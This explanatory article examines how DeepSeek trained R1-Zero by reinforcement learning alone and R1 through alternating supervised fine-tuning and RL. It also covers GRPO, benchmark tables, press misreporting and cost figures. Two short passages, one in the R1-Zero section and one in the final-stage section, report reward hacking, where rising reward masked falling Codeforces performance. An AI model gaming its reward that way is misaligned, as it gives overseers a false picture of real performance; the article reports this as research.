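# Was DeepSeek-R1 trained purely by reinforcement learning, without supervised data?

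## One paper, two models: how R1-Zero was trained

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It reasons at length in writing before it answers, and it scored about as well on mathematics and programming tests as o1, the reasoning model of the American company OpenAI. People soon claimed that DeepSeek had trained R1 purely by reinforcement learning, with no supervised data, so that the model had in effect taught itself to reason.

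The claim is true of R1-Zero but not of R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that introduced R1, describes both models. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a pretrained network. R1, the model behind the chatbot, also went through two rounds of supervised fine-tuning. In its release note for R1, DeepSeek (2025) advertised a performance boost "with minimal labeled data", which implies that it used some.

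### The usual order, and the step DeepSeek left out

Training a model of this kind starts with pretraining, in which developers adjust a network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge collection of documents. The resulting base model can continue almost any text plausibly, but developers have not yet trained it to be an assistant, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions of the same sort. R1-Zero and R1 both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and uses 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, including a good deal of mathematics and code with the reasoning written out.

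Developers then have two main ways to make a base model useful. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train the model to imitate example answers written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and training shifts the model towards the answers that scored higher. For a reasoning model, SFT requires complete example answers, including the chain of thought (the reasoning text before the final answer), while RL requires only a way to score what the model has written.

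Most developers do SFT first and RL second. SFT gives the model a decent starting style by having it imitate examples, and RL then refines that style with a reward. DeepSeek skipped SFT for R1-Zero, on the hypothesis that human examples might narrow what the model tries. Solutions that people write down often omit the checking and backtracking, so a model that imitates them gets little practice in either.

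DeepSeek started the R1-Zero run from the base model. DeepSeek also has a chat model, called simply DeepSeek-V3, which it made from the same base using SFT and then RL. If the R1-Zero run had started from that chat model, it would have inherited supervised training, and the claim that RL alone was used would be false even for R1-Zero.

### The template and the rewards

DeepSeek put every training question into one short template. The template describes a conversation in which an assistant first reasons through a problem inside "think" tags and then gives the user the answer inside "answer" tags. It has no worked example or advice on method, because DeepSeek wanted to observe what RL would produce without hints about content. Still, people wrote the instruction to reason first, so R1-Zero did not have to discover that step.

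The questions had to have answers a program could check. DeepSeek's list of reasoning questions for RL includes 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming competitions, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in the sciences and 15,000 logic problems. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with only two rule-based rewards, meaning scores from fixed checks. The accuracy reward for a mathematics problem was 1 if the final answer matched the reference answer and 0 if it did not; for a programming problem, the check was a set of test cases. The format reward went to answers that kept their reasoning inside the think tags. DeepSeek added the two with equal weight, so the paper's introduction is slightly too strong in describing the reward as resting solely on correctness. Neither check measured the quality of the reasoning, so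 a correct answer received the same accuracy reward whether the reasoning was clear or muddled.

DeepSeek used no reward model for R1-Zero. A reward model is a second trained network that scores answers where no fixed check exists, and chatbot developers commonly train one on human preferences. Over a long run, the model in training can drift towards answers that the reward model scores too highly, a problem known as reward hacking. DeepSeek had seen this happen in large-scale RL, and retraining the reward model to keep up would have taken more computing and complicated the run.

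Nobody wrote solutions for R1-Zero to copy or rated its outputs, but the run did depend on an answer key. Whether that counts as "supervised data" depends partly on how the term is defined. It doesn't in the sense that separates SFT from RL, because the reference answers were used only to score the model's outputs as 1 or 0, never as text to imitate.

### How GRPO turns scores into training

A bare score of 1 or 0 does not tell the training procedure how strongly to react. DeepSeek's RL algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), settles this by comparing answers to the same question. The model writes a group of answers, 16 in this run, and each answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ gets an "advantage":

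$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and we count only the accuracy reward, the mean reward is 4/16 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training then makes the four correct answers more probable and the twelve wrong ones less probable.

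If only 1 answer in 16 is correct, its advantage rises to about +3.87, so a rare success on a hard question strongly influences training. If all 16 answers are wrong, or all 16 are right, every reward equals the mean and no answer is favored over the others. This kind of RL can therefore only work on questions the model already gets right some of the time. Similarly, once all 16 answers use the tags properly, the format reward adds the same amount to each and cancels out.

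The advantages go into the quantity that training tries to maximise:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{ref})\Big)$$

Here $G$ is the group size, 16, and $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the current model divided by its probability under the slightly older model that wrote it. The objective increases when $\rho_i$ rises for an answer with a positive advantage or falls for one with a negative advantage. The clip removes any gain from moving the ratio beyond a set range, so that one batch of answers cannot change the model too much. The last term penalizes moving away from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek set its weight $\beta$ to only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, which let R1-Zero move far from its starting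 point.

Each step used 32 questions and generated 512 answers, 16 for each question. DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps, generating about 5.3 million answers in total. The training took roughly 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips.

The more common algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs another network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict the eventual reward from a half-written answer. That prediction is hard when the model may later discard what it has just written. GRPO compares each answer with the group average instead. In DeepSeek's own comparison, on mathematics problems with a much smaller model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at its usual setting but came close after careful tuning. GRPO's advantage therefore seems to be mostly that it needs less computation and tuning.

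### What came out

DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress during training using AIME 2024, a US high-school mathematics competition. It measured pass@1, the share of single attempts that are correct, averaged over 64 attempts at each problem. R1-Zero started at 15.6%. Its final score was 71.0% in the version of the paper that DeepSeek posted in January 2025, but 77.9% in the revised version and in the peer-reviewed *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek toned down anthropomorphic descriptions and clarified technical details during peer review, but these changes don't explain the different score.

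Articles about R1-Zero also quote a score of 86.7%, which comes from majority voting, in which the model answers each problem several times and the most frequent answer counts. This score is not directly comparable to another model's single-attempt score.

The improvement was greatest on hard problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems in five grades of difficulty, R1-Zero soon reached 90 to 95% on the three easiest grades and stayed there, while on the hardest grade it climbed from about 55% to 90%. Its answers also grew longer throughout training. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer, from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both length and accuracy jumped. DeepSeek attributes the steady growth in length solely to the model's own adaptation, but at least that jump followed a manual change to the training settings.

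There is a second reason to be cautious about length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, a critique from March 2025, identifies a bias in GRPO that artificially lengthens answers, especially wrong ones. Some of the extra text may therefore be a by-product of the algorithm, though it is very unlikely that all of it is padding, given how much accuracy rose.

The best-known evidence that R1-Zero had learned to reflect is a transcript from a version of the model partway through training. The model has to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. It squares both sides, rearranges, squares again and gets a fourth-degree equation. Then it stops and writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It goes back to the original equation and starts again.

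DeepSeek presented this as an "aha moment" for the model and for its own researchers. The extract itself is less dramatic. The model abandons correct algebra and starts its second attempt with the same squaring step as the first, and the printed text stops before any answer.

The word counts are better evidence than the anecdote. Three people drew up a list of reflective words, such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and DeepSeek counted them throughout the run. Their frequency rose five- to seven-fold. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000, around when the length limit doubled. RL clearly made such language far more common but did not necessarily create it, since *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* also reports "aha" passages from DeepSeek-V3-Base before any RL. Word counts also cannot show what the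 network is doing when it writes "wait". In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati, an Arizona State University computer scientist who reviewed the *Nature* paper, calls it premature to draw conclusions about the inner workings of any DeepSeek model.

### Why DeepSeek did not stop there

R1-Zero was good at solving problems but made a poor product. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. DeepSeek attributes the mixing to the base model, whose training text was mostly in those two languages. The rewards did not discourage it, because a correct answer scored the same whatever language the reasoning was in. The part addressed to the user, which came after the reasoning, often gave the final answer without explanation.

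R1-Zero was also weak outside the subjects that DeepSeek had rewarded, notably in writing and open-ended question answering. The natural comparison is with DeepSeek-V3, the chat model that came from the same base by the conventional route. These are the scores that *DeepSeek-R1* reports for the two:

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics, pass@1) | 39.2 | 77.9 |
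| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad, pass@1) | 43.2 | 88.1 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science, pass@1) | 59.1 | 75.8 |
| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 86.1 | 46.6 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6 | 12.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests, win rate) | 70.0 | 24.7 |

The two training runs differed in more than the presence of SFT, so this is not a controlled experiment, but the results split as one would expect. R1-Zero is far better at tasks where a final answer can be marked right or wrong, and far worse at following instructions and writing well. It is also worse at code editing, even though its RL data included competition programming. DeepSeek could not simply extend the same method to these tasks, because no fixed check exists for a good essay. It built R1 to fix these weaknesses, and went back to supervised data to do so.

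## How the released R1 was trained

DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages, alternating between SFT and RL. It also tested the three intermediate models, called Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3, so we can see what each stage did.

| Stage | Starting model | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | SFT on a few thousand examples | Dev1 |
| 2 | Dev1 | RL on reasoning questions | Dev2 |
| 3 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | SFT on 804,745 examples | Dev3 |
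| 4 | Dev3 | RL on reasoning and general questions | R1 |

DeepSeek used R1-Zero to generate text for the first stage, but no stage started from R1-Zero itself, so R1 is not a further-trained version of it. For stage 3, DeepSeek went back to the base model instead of continuing from Dev2.

### Stage 1: the cold-start examples

DeepSeek calls the first set of examples "cold-start data" because the model trains on them before RL begins. The January version of *DeepSeek-R1* explains that RL straight from a base model is unstable at first, and that DeepSeek wanted reasoning people could read. The revised version calls the motivation for using them "primarily product-driven".

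To make the examples, DeepSeek collected thousands of reasoning questions and had R1-Zero answer each one several times. It kept only the answers that were correct and readable. A program checked the mathematics, and simple rules removed answers that repeated themselves or mixed languages.

Human annotators then rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural, conversational style. DeepSeek gave these to a language model as examples for rewriting more of the data, and people checked the results. DeepSeek also had its chat model, DeepSeek-V3, translate mixed-language reasoning into the language of the question. Because R1-Zero often gave only the final answer, DeepSeek-V3 also wrote a proper solution for the user. For very easy sums, DeepSeek-V3 wrote the reasoning, following short samples such as one for 5 + 4, so that R1 would not learn to reason at length about them.

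The reasoning steps therefore came mostly from R1-Zero, while the wording came from people and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek chose the first person because it believed users find it more engaging. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, whereas R1 more often writes "I". One mathematics example from R1's later training data begins with "Alright, so I'm trying to solve this problem" and further on includes "Wait, that seems too simplified."

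DeepSeek warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should. It says that R1's vivid reasoning patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and are not a sign of human-like intelligence or autonomous problem-solving. The evidence from R1-Zero still holds, since its use of reflective words rose before any rewriting took place. But DeepSeek preferred cold-start examples that included reflection and checking, so R1 learned that habit partly by imitation. R1 writing "wait" in the chatbot is therefore not evidence that it discovered self-correction by itself.

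### Stage 2: RL with a language reward

DeepSeek next gave Dev1 the same kind of large-scale RL as R1-Zero, again using GRPO and questions with checkable answers. The main addition was a reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words in the chain of thought}}$$

DeepSeek added this language-consistency score directly to the accuracy reward. A correct answer with 900 of its 1,000 words of reasoning in the right language gets 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. A correct answer with half in the right language gets 1.5, and a wrong answer entirely in the right language gets 1. A wrong answer can therefore never score higher than a correct one.

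When a question is easy enough that all 16 answers in a group are correct, they all get the same accuracy reward, but their scores on the new language reward can still differ. GRPO then pushes the model towards the answers that mix languages least.

DeepSeek tested the reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. The model's language stayed consistent with the reward, but without it the model mixed languages more and more as RL continued. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and lowered coding scores slightly. DeepSeek accepted this loss because people find the output easier to read.

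### Stage 3: back to the base model

Dev2 was a strong reasoner, but DeepSeek had trained it almost entirely on reasoning. DeepSeek then used it to produce examples for a much larger round of SFT.

DeepSeek did this by rejection sampling, which means generating several answers to each question and keeping only the correct ones. A simple rule could not check the answers to some of the new questions, so DeepSeek-V3 judged Dev2's answers to those by comparing them with reference answers. DeepSeek also removed chains of thought that contained mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.

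The finished set had 804,745 examples:

| Subject | Examples | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 |
| Science and technology (STEM) | 10,124 | 4,929 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 |

The first four rows add up to 626,933 examples, or 78% of the set. These examples are much longer than the general ones, so they make up about 94% of the text.

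DeepSeek then fine-tuned the original DeepSeek-V3-Base on this set for two or three passes. The set included Dev2's outputs, but training did not start from Dev2's weights (parameter values). One likely benefit of starting again from the base model is that it could learn reasoning and general tasks together, instead of learning general tasks after it had specialized.

Because of the restart, the model that would become R1 had been through SFT but no RL by the end of stage 3. The RL used to train R1-Zero and Dev2 had influenced it only through the text those models generated. R1's weights were trained with RL only in stage 4, for 1,700 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero.

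### Who wrote the supervised data?

Models generated most of R1's supervised examples. Dev2 produced the reasoning answers, which are typically thousands of tokens long. The whole set contains about 4.3 billion tokens, far more than annotators could reasonably have written. The generated reasoning also included the checking and backtracking that DeepSeek wanted.

The general examples covered writing, factual questions, translation, some software engineering and questions about the model itself. DeepSeek reused some of them from the SFT data for DeepSeek-V3. For some tasks, it had DeepSeek-V3 write a chain of thought before the answer, but it included none for simple queries such as "hello".

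In one example, the user requests a short poem ending in "was tentacles all along". The reasoning begins, "Okay, I need to help the user write a short poem", and then covers themes and a rhyme scheme. DeepSeek had asked for reasoning in this style, with short paragraphs, a conversational tone, and an opening that establishes what the user needs. Human annotators then checked the outputs for accuracy.

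People rewrote some of the cold-start reasoning, checked model-written examples and decided what good reasoning should look like. People had also written many of the exam and competition problems, along with the reference answers DeepSeek used to discard wrong solutions. DeepSeek's phrase "minimal labeled data" fairly describes how little of the reasoning people wrote, but it would be misleading as a description of how much supervised fine-tuning R1 received.

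### Stage 4: the last round of RL

In the final stage, DeepSeek ran 1,700 more steps of RL. It again used rule-based rewards for reasoning questions. No fixed check exists for whether a response in ordinary conversation is helpful and harmless, so DeepSeek scored those responses with two reward models, trained on ranked responses that other models had generated.

The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The harmlessness model scored the whole response, because harmful content could also appear in the chain of thought.

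DeepSeek used these reward models only in the last 400 steps, which limited how long R1 could learn to exploit their mistakes. DeepSeek had seen this problem, called reward hacking, with the helpfulness model. As training went on, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell.

### What each stage changed

DeepSeek tested the intermediate models on the same benchmarks as R1-Zero and R1. The table gives their scores in mathematics, instruction following and the hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming test:

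| Model | AIME 2024 (pass@1) | IF-Eval | LiveCodeBench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 46.6 | 17.1 |
| Dev1 (after stage 1) | 59.0 | 71.7 | 23.2 |
| Dev2 (after stage 2) | 74.0 | 72.0 | 30.4 |
| Dev3 (after stage 3) | 78.1 | 78.1 | 33.2 |
| R1 (after stage 4) | 79.8 | 83.3 | 34.4 |

Dev1 was trained from the same base model as R1-Zero, not from R1-Zero itself, so the 19-point drop in AIME score between the first two rows does not show that SFT made the model worse. The base model scored 15.6% on AIME at the start of R1-Zero's training, and a few thousand examples were enough to raise that to 59.0%. However, R1-Zero could supply those examples only after its long RL run.

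The instruction-following scores are similar in this respect. The base model scored 58.6 on IF-Eval, so R1-Zero ended up below its starting point and Dev1 well above it. (Developers often prompt base models differently in tests, so the exact differences may not mean much.)

Stage 2 gives the clearest evidence about RL because it started directly from Dev1. RL on checkable questions improved the skills it rewarded, raising the AIME score by 15 points and the hard programming score by about 7. It barely changed the score on IF-Eval, which tests instruction following.

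Stage 3 shows how much a model can gain by imitation. Dev3 had never been through RL, yet it scored higher on all three tests than Dev2, which had written most of its training examples. Selecting correct answers probably helped, because it kept Dev2's failures out of those examples. The new general data may explain much of the gain on IF-Eval.

The final stage added 5.2 points on IF-Eval but only 1.7 on AIME 2024. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so that gain and R1's 1.9-point lead over R1-Zero each amount to about half a problem and may not be meaningful. The lead was much larger in the January version of the paper, which gave R1-Zero a lower score.

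### Did SFT help or hurt reasoning?

R1-Zero still scores higher than R1 on some reasoning tests, with 75.8 against 71.5 on the science test GPQA Diamond and 88.1 against 78.8 on the Chinese mathematics olympiad. But R1 is far ahead in competitive programming, with a Codeforces rating of 2029 against 1444.

Guo and colleagues argue that SFT can hold back a model's exploration. R1-Zero's lead in science fits this view, but R1's lead in programming does not. Even Dev1, straight after the first round of SFT, did better than R1-Zero on hard programming problems. The argument is also about solutions written by people, so it applies less directly to R1, whose SFT examples came mostly from models.

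SFT is only one of many differences between R1 and R1-Zero. R1 also had a language reward, general training data, reward models and far fewer RL steps on its own weights. Some of R1's weaknesses may come from RL. On a test of factual questions in Chinese, R1 scores 63.7, below both R1-Zero at 66.4 and DeepSeek-V3 at 68.0. DeepSeek attributes the gap with DeepSeek-V3 mainly to the safety part of R1's RL, which made the model refuse some questions, and says R1 could have scored above 70 without it.

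To measure the effect of SFT, DeepSeek would have had to train two models with the same RL, one with SFT beforehand and one without. The existing scores show that a model can do very well on checkable problems without SFT, and that the full four-stage process produced a far more useful assistant. They don't show how much of that improvement came from SFT. DeepSeek concludes that both methods are "indispensable" because RL finds long chains of reasoning that people would be unlikely to write down, and SFT covers tasks such as creative writing, for which a reliable reward is hard to define.

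### The distilled models had no RL

Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six smaller "DeepSeek-R1-Distill" models. It made them by distillation, which means training existing models on text generated by a stronger one. Four started from Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and two from Meta's Llama models. They range from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, and the smallest can run on an ordinary laptop, unlike R1.

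DeepSeek trained the distilled models with SFT only, without any RL, on the same set of about 800,000 examples that it used in stage 3. These models are in effect smaller counterparts of Dev3. DeepSeek describes the set as generated with R1, but the reasoning examples came from Dev2, before R1 was finished.

They still reason well. The version with 32 billion parameters, based on Qwen2.5-32B, scores 72.6% on AIME 2024. To see whether RL could do as well at this size, DeepSeek took the same base model and trained it by RL alone for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science:

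| Test | Distilled (SFT only) | RL only |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (pass@1) | 72.6 | 47.0 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 94.3 | 91.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 62.1 | 55.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 57.2 | 40.2 |

For a model of this size, copying a stronger model's reasoning clearly worked better than trying to discover good reasoning through RL, and it took much less compute once the stronger model existed. This doesn't show that SFT can replace RL altogether, because the examples came from a larger model that had learned through RL. DeepSeek found that adding RL after distillation improved the small models considerably, but it released only the SFT versions.

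### DeepSeek's later models

DeepSeek continued to use supervised training in later models. For the model in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), it used RL to train specialist models in areas such as mathematics and programming, fine-tuned the main model on their outputs, and then ran a single RL stage across all areas. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it trained each specialist with SFT and then RL. It then combined the specialists by having the final model write its own answers and training it to match the specialists' probabilities for each token. This replaced the single RL stage used for V3.2.

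## How coverage in 2025 merged the two models

DeepSeek published its account of R1's training stages when it released the model, so reporters could check how it had made R1. Several outlets nevertheless attributed R1-Zero's training to R1, some in articles that described both models correctly a few paragraphs later. The examples below show the forms this mistake took, but not how common it was. *The DeepSeek Series*, a technical overview on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, refers to DeepSeek's claims being "taken out of context and spread widely", but that remark is general and doesn't measure how often this mistake occurred.

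### The first reports, January 2025

VentureBeat, an American technology news site, covered the release under the headline *Open-source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1*. In the story, however, it wrote that R1 uses "a combination of RL and supervised fine-tuning" and quoted DeepSeek's summary of the training stages at length. The story was mostly correct, but readers who saw only the headline were misinformed.

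A week later VentureBeat published a longer explanation of DeepSeek's methods that contradicts itself. It first said that DeepSeek had challenged the usual approach by "skipping SFT entirely", which forced R1 to develop its own reasoning, but then that the team had brought back a limited amount of SFT in the final stages. Further down, it said that DeepSeek had made R1 as a new model from the V3 base, starting with SFT.

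Only the last of these versions has the order right. R1's second round of SFT was much too large to be called "limited". DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero only for correct final answers and for format, but VentureBeat wrote that it had also rewarded the logic of the model's reasoning.

BGR, a consumer technology site, attributed the "aha moment" transcript to R1, although R1-Zero produced it and BGR reprinted the paper's paragraph with R1-Zero's name in the heading. BGR sensibly cautioned that the remark would be less impressive if the developers had told the model to mark such moments. It believed that outsiders could not see the prompt, but DeepSeek had published R1-Zero's template in the same paper, and the template contains no such instruction.

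Windows Central's *DeepSeek outperforms OpenAI's reasoning model at just 3% of the cost* attributed R1's "astonishing reasoning capabilities" to pure reinforcement learning, then listed R1's test results, including 79.8% on AIME 2024. This combined R1-Zero's training method with R1's score. DeepSeek's paper at the time gave R1-Zero 71.0% on that test. Later, the article mentioned R1-Zero as an earlier version and correctly connected the "aha moment" with it.

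Windows Central also wrote that R1 was "based on" R1-Zero, and VentureBeat's release story called R1 an enhanced version of it. R1 actually started from the base model and learned much of its reasoning style by imitation. Their mistake is smaller than saying R1 was trained purely by RL, but it makes that error easier because it implies that RL alone produced R1's reasoning and SFT only tidied up the presentation.

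### Wording that invited the mistake

Some of the confusion began with DeepSeek, which gave the two models nearly the same name and described them in one paper with only R1 in the title. AI Singapore's *How to Train LLMs to “Think” (o1 & DeepSeek-R1)* (2025) noted that the headlines were also about R1, and argued that R1-Zero mattered because it had developed reasoning abilities without being taught them.

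The January version of *DeepSeek-R1* distinguishes the two models in its abstract. In the introduction, however, DeepSeek described its goal as exploring whether language models could learn to reason "without any supervised data", and did not name R1-Zero until two sentences later. It used the phrase again, in bold, in the section on R1-Zero. The phrase is accurate in context, but it is easy to take out of context and apply to R1, the model in the title.

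The term "cold start" caused a different problem, because people used it with nearly opposite meanings. DeepSeek used it for R1's first set of SFT examples. In *Understanding Reasoning LLMs*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2025) called R1-Zero's training a "cold start" because it had no SFT step. He later explained in a reply on his newsletter, Ahead of AI, that he meant starting without warming up the model with SFT.

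Raschka's usage makes sense, but a reader who learned the term "cold start" from him could easily take DeepSeek's statement that it had trained R1 with "cold-start data" to mean that R1 had skipped SFT. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert follows DeepSeek's usage in his Interconnects article *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs*. He wrote that the cold start of SFT on reasoning traces had improved the final R1, and that he expected most researchers not to bother training a model like R1-Zero.

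DeepSeek's later wording was less clear than its first. The abstract of the paper in *Nature*, published in September 2025, attributes the improvement in reasoning to "pure reinforcement learning" and names neither model. DeepSeek kept this wording in the revised version it posted in January 2026, and in the conclusion it also referred to "pure RL methods like DeepSeek-R1", which is wrong if it refers to the full training of the released model. The revision came too late to explain any coverage in 2025, but it shows that DeepSeek itself did not always distinguish the two models.

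Specialists repeated this shorthand as well. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey that first appeared in 2024 and now covers R1, begins its account by crediting R1 with showing what pure RL can do. It then correctly explains that R1-Zero skipped SFT and that R1 alternated between SFT and RL, but wrongly says that DeepSeek applied the large SFT round to the model from stage 2 instead of going back to the base model.

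### Accounts that kept the models apart

Accurate explanations were available while the models were still new. *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that after pretraining, RL alone had been enough for R1-Zero to learn strategies such as double-checking its answers. It added that DeepSeek had fine-tuned R1 on a small number of long reasoning examples before RL to prevent problems such as mixing languages. AI Singapore made the same distinction, describing R1-Zero's training as exclusively RL and R1's as a mixture of SFT and RL.

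However, DeepLearning.AI mentioned only the first, small round of SFT, and not the second, which was more than a hundred times larger. DeepSeek's January abstract also leaves out the second round, though it mentions that R1 used "multi-stage training and cold-start data before RL". Readers of a correct summary could therefore still think that R1 was almost entirely a product of RL, with a few thousand examples to get it started.

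Raschka's article is better on this point. He describes both rounds of SFT and says the second used about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others. He also treats RL alone, as in R1-Zero, and SFT followed by RL, as in R1, as two separate ways to build a reasoning model. He considers the first mainly of interest to researchers and the second the better choice for a product. Even so, his short overview calls R1 "built upon DeepSeek-R1-Zero", and only the longer explanation makes clear that DeepSeek went back to V3.

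### The *Nature* paper and a second wave of coverage

*Nature* published the peer-reviewed version of the paper on 17 September 2025. Scientific American, reprinting *Nature*'s news story, reported that R1 was thought to be the first major large language model to go through peer review. By then people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The publication gave journalists a reason to explain the training again, eight months after the release, and some repeated the earlier mistake.

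The news story itself, for example, describes DeepSeek's major innovation as using pure reinforcement learning "to create R1" and mentions neither R1-Zero nor SFT. It also contrasts this process with teaching a model to follow reasoning examples that people had selected, which DeepSeek did in R1's first stage. The story quotes Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the paper, as saying that pure RL can achieve very high performance. That is a fair conclusion from R1-Zero's results, but in an article that names only R1, it reads as a description of how DeepSeek made R1.

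*Nature*'s press release was more accurate in some respects but more confusing in others. The English text on Nature Asia's page (2025) credits pure RL with improving the model's reasoning, but notes that R1's training included a stage of "further training under human supervision". It gives separate AIME scores for R1-Zero (77.9%) and R1 (79.8%) but does not explain how the two models differ. Its short description of R1's training combines good examples of problem solving, which DeepSeek used for R1, with the template and rewards from R1-Zero's run, as if they belonged to a single process.

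*DeepSeek-R1 Training Method Published in Nature* (2025), from the Chinese business news site TMTPost, repeats this wording and follows the press release almost point by point, mentioning both pure RL and human supervision. A reader could reasonably wonder how a model trained by pure RL also had a supervised stage.

An explainer in the Indian newspaper *The Hindu* had a similar afterlife. Its headline was "How the DeepSeek-R1 AI model was taught to teach itself to reason", and several websites for people preparing for India's civil service exams published summaries of it. The summaries differ on the point that matters:

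| Summary | What it credits to R1 | What it credits to R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Vision IAS | Learning to reason without human examples; AIME accuracy rising from 15.6% to 86.7% | Nothing |
| SuperKalam | Teaching itself to reason without human-made examples | AIME accuracy rising from 15.6% to 77.9% |
| Chinmaya IAS | Training "primarily" by RL | Learning entirely by trial and error |

Vision IAS credited R1 with R1-Zero's improvement, and the second percentage it gave is a majority-vote score, which is not comparable with the first. SuperKalam used the comparable single-attempt scores and named the right model, although it described R1 as self-taught. Chinmaya IAS was the most accurate, using "primarily" for R1 and "entirely" for R1-Zero. Two of the three summaries mention R1-Zero, so the newspaper probably distinguished the two models and Vision IAS omitted the distinction.

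Some coverage went further and left out the human role altogether. The Lifeboat Foundation's *The AI model that teaches itself to think through problems* reposts the opening of a September news story whose full headline adds "no humans required". The story claims that DeepSeek taught R1 to reason "without human input". This is an exaggeration even for R1-Zero, since people chose its questions and rewards, and it is false for R1, which also had human annotators.

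Science News handled the question better than most. It wrote that DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero and R1 "exclusively or significantly" through trial and error, which covers both models. But in explaining how R1 differed, it described only an additional RL stage with a reward for keeping to one language. R1's training did include that reward, but the article left out the two rounds of supervised fine-tuning.

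### The figures behind "cheap"

Many articles linked R1's low cost to its training method. BGR wrote that reinforcement learning had made R1 cheaper to train than o1. But the cost figures in circulation measured several different things, and none shows that DeepSeek saved money by skipping SFT.

The claim that R1 cost 3% as much as o1, or 95% less, comes from the prices customers paid to use the models. According to VentureBeat's release story, DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1. Both of R1's prices were therefore about 3.7% of o1's. Windows Central quoted $0.14 for R1 and $7.50 for o1, or about 2%, but these were apparently the discounted rates for repeated input.

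A model's price per token reflects the cost of running it, plus any margin the company adds. That cost depends mostly on the network's size and design and on how efficiently the company uses its chips. SFT changes the values of a model's parameters but adds no new ones. R1-Zero and R1 are the same size, so generating a token takes about the same amount of computing with either, and leaving out SFT would not have lowered R1's running cost per token.

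The other well-known figure, about $5.6 million or "$6 million", is a training cost for DeepSeek-V3, not R1. VentureBeat's follow-up attributed it to the base model and warned that nobody outside DeepSeek knew the full budget. Raschka explained that the estimate was the computing time for V3's final training run multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour. He thought people who cited it as R1's cost had probably confused the two models. In early 2025 DeepSeek had not yet published a cost for R1, so any figure for it was a guess.

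DeepSeek filled this gap in the supplementary material to the *Nature* paper. It used the same assumed price of $2 per hour, so we can put its figures beside the one for V3:

| Work | Chip hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, final training run | about 2.8 million | about $5.6 million |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the SFT data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The last three rows add up to $294,000, which became another headline figure. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek reveals secrets of low-cost AI model* reported that DeepSeek had built R1 for under $300,000. Scientific American also used $300,000 in its subheading, but added in the text that DeepSeek had spent about $6 million on the base model. Without a strong base model, the later stages would have had nothing to improve. The $294,000 is about 5% of the combined total of $5.9 million.

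Even the combined total covers only part of the cost of developing R1. It is an estimate of what renting the chips would have cost for particular pieces of work, and it excludes salaries and the trial runs that DeepSeek did on a smaller model with a different type of chip. The $10,000 for SFT data likewise covers only computing, so it excludes anything DeepSeek paid its annotators.

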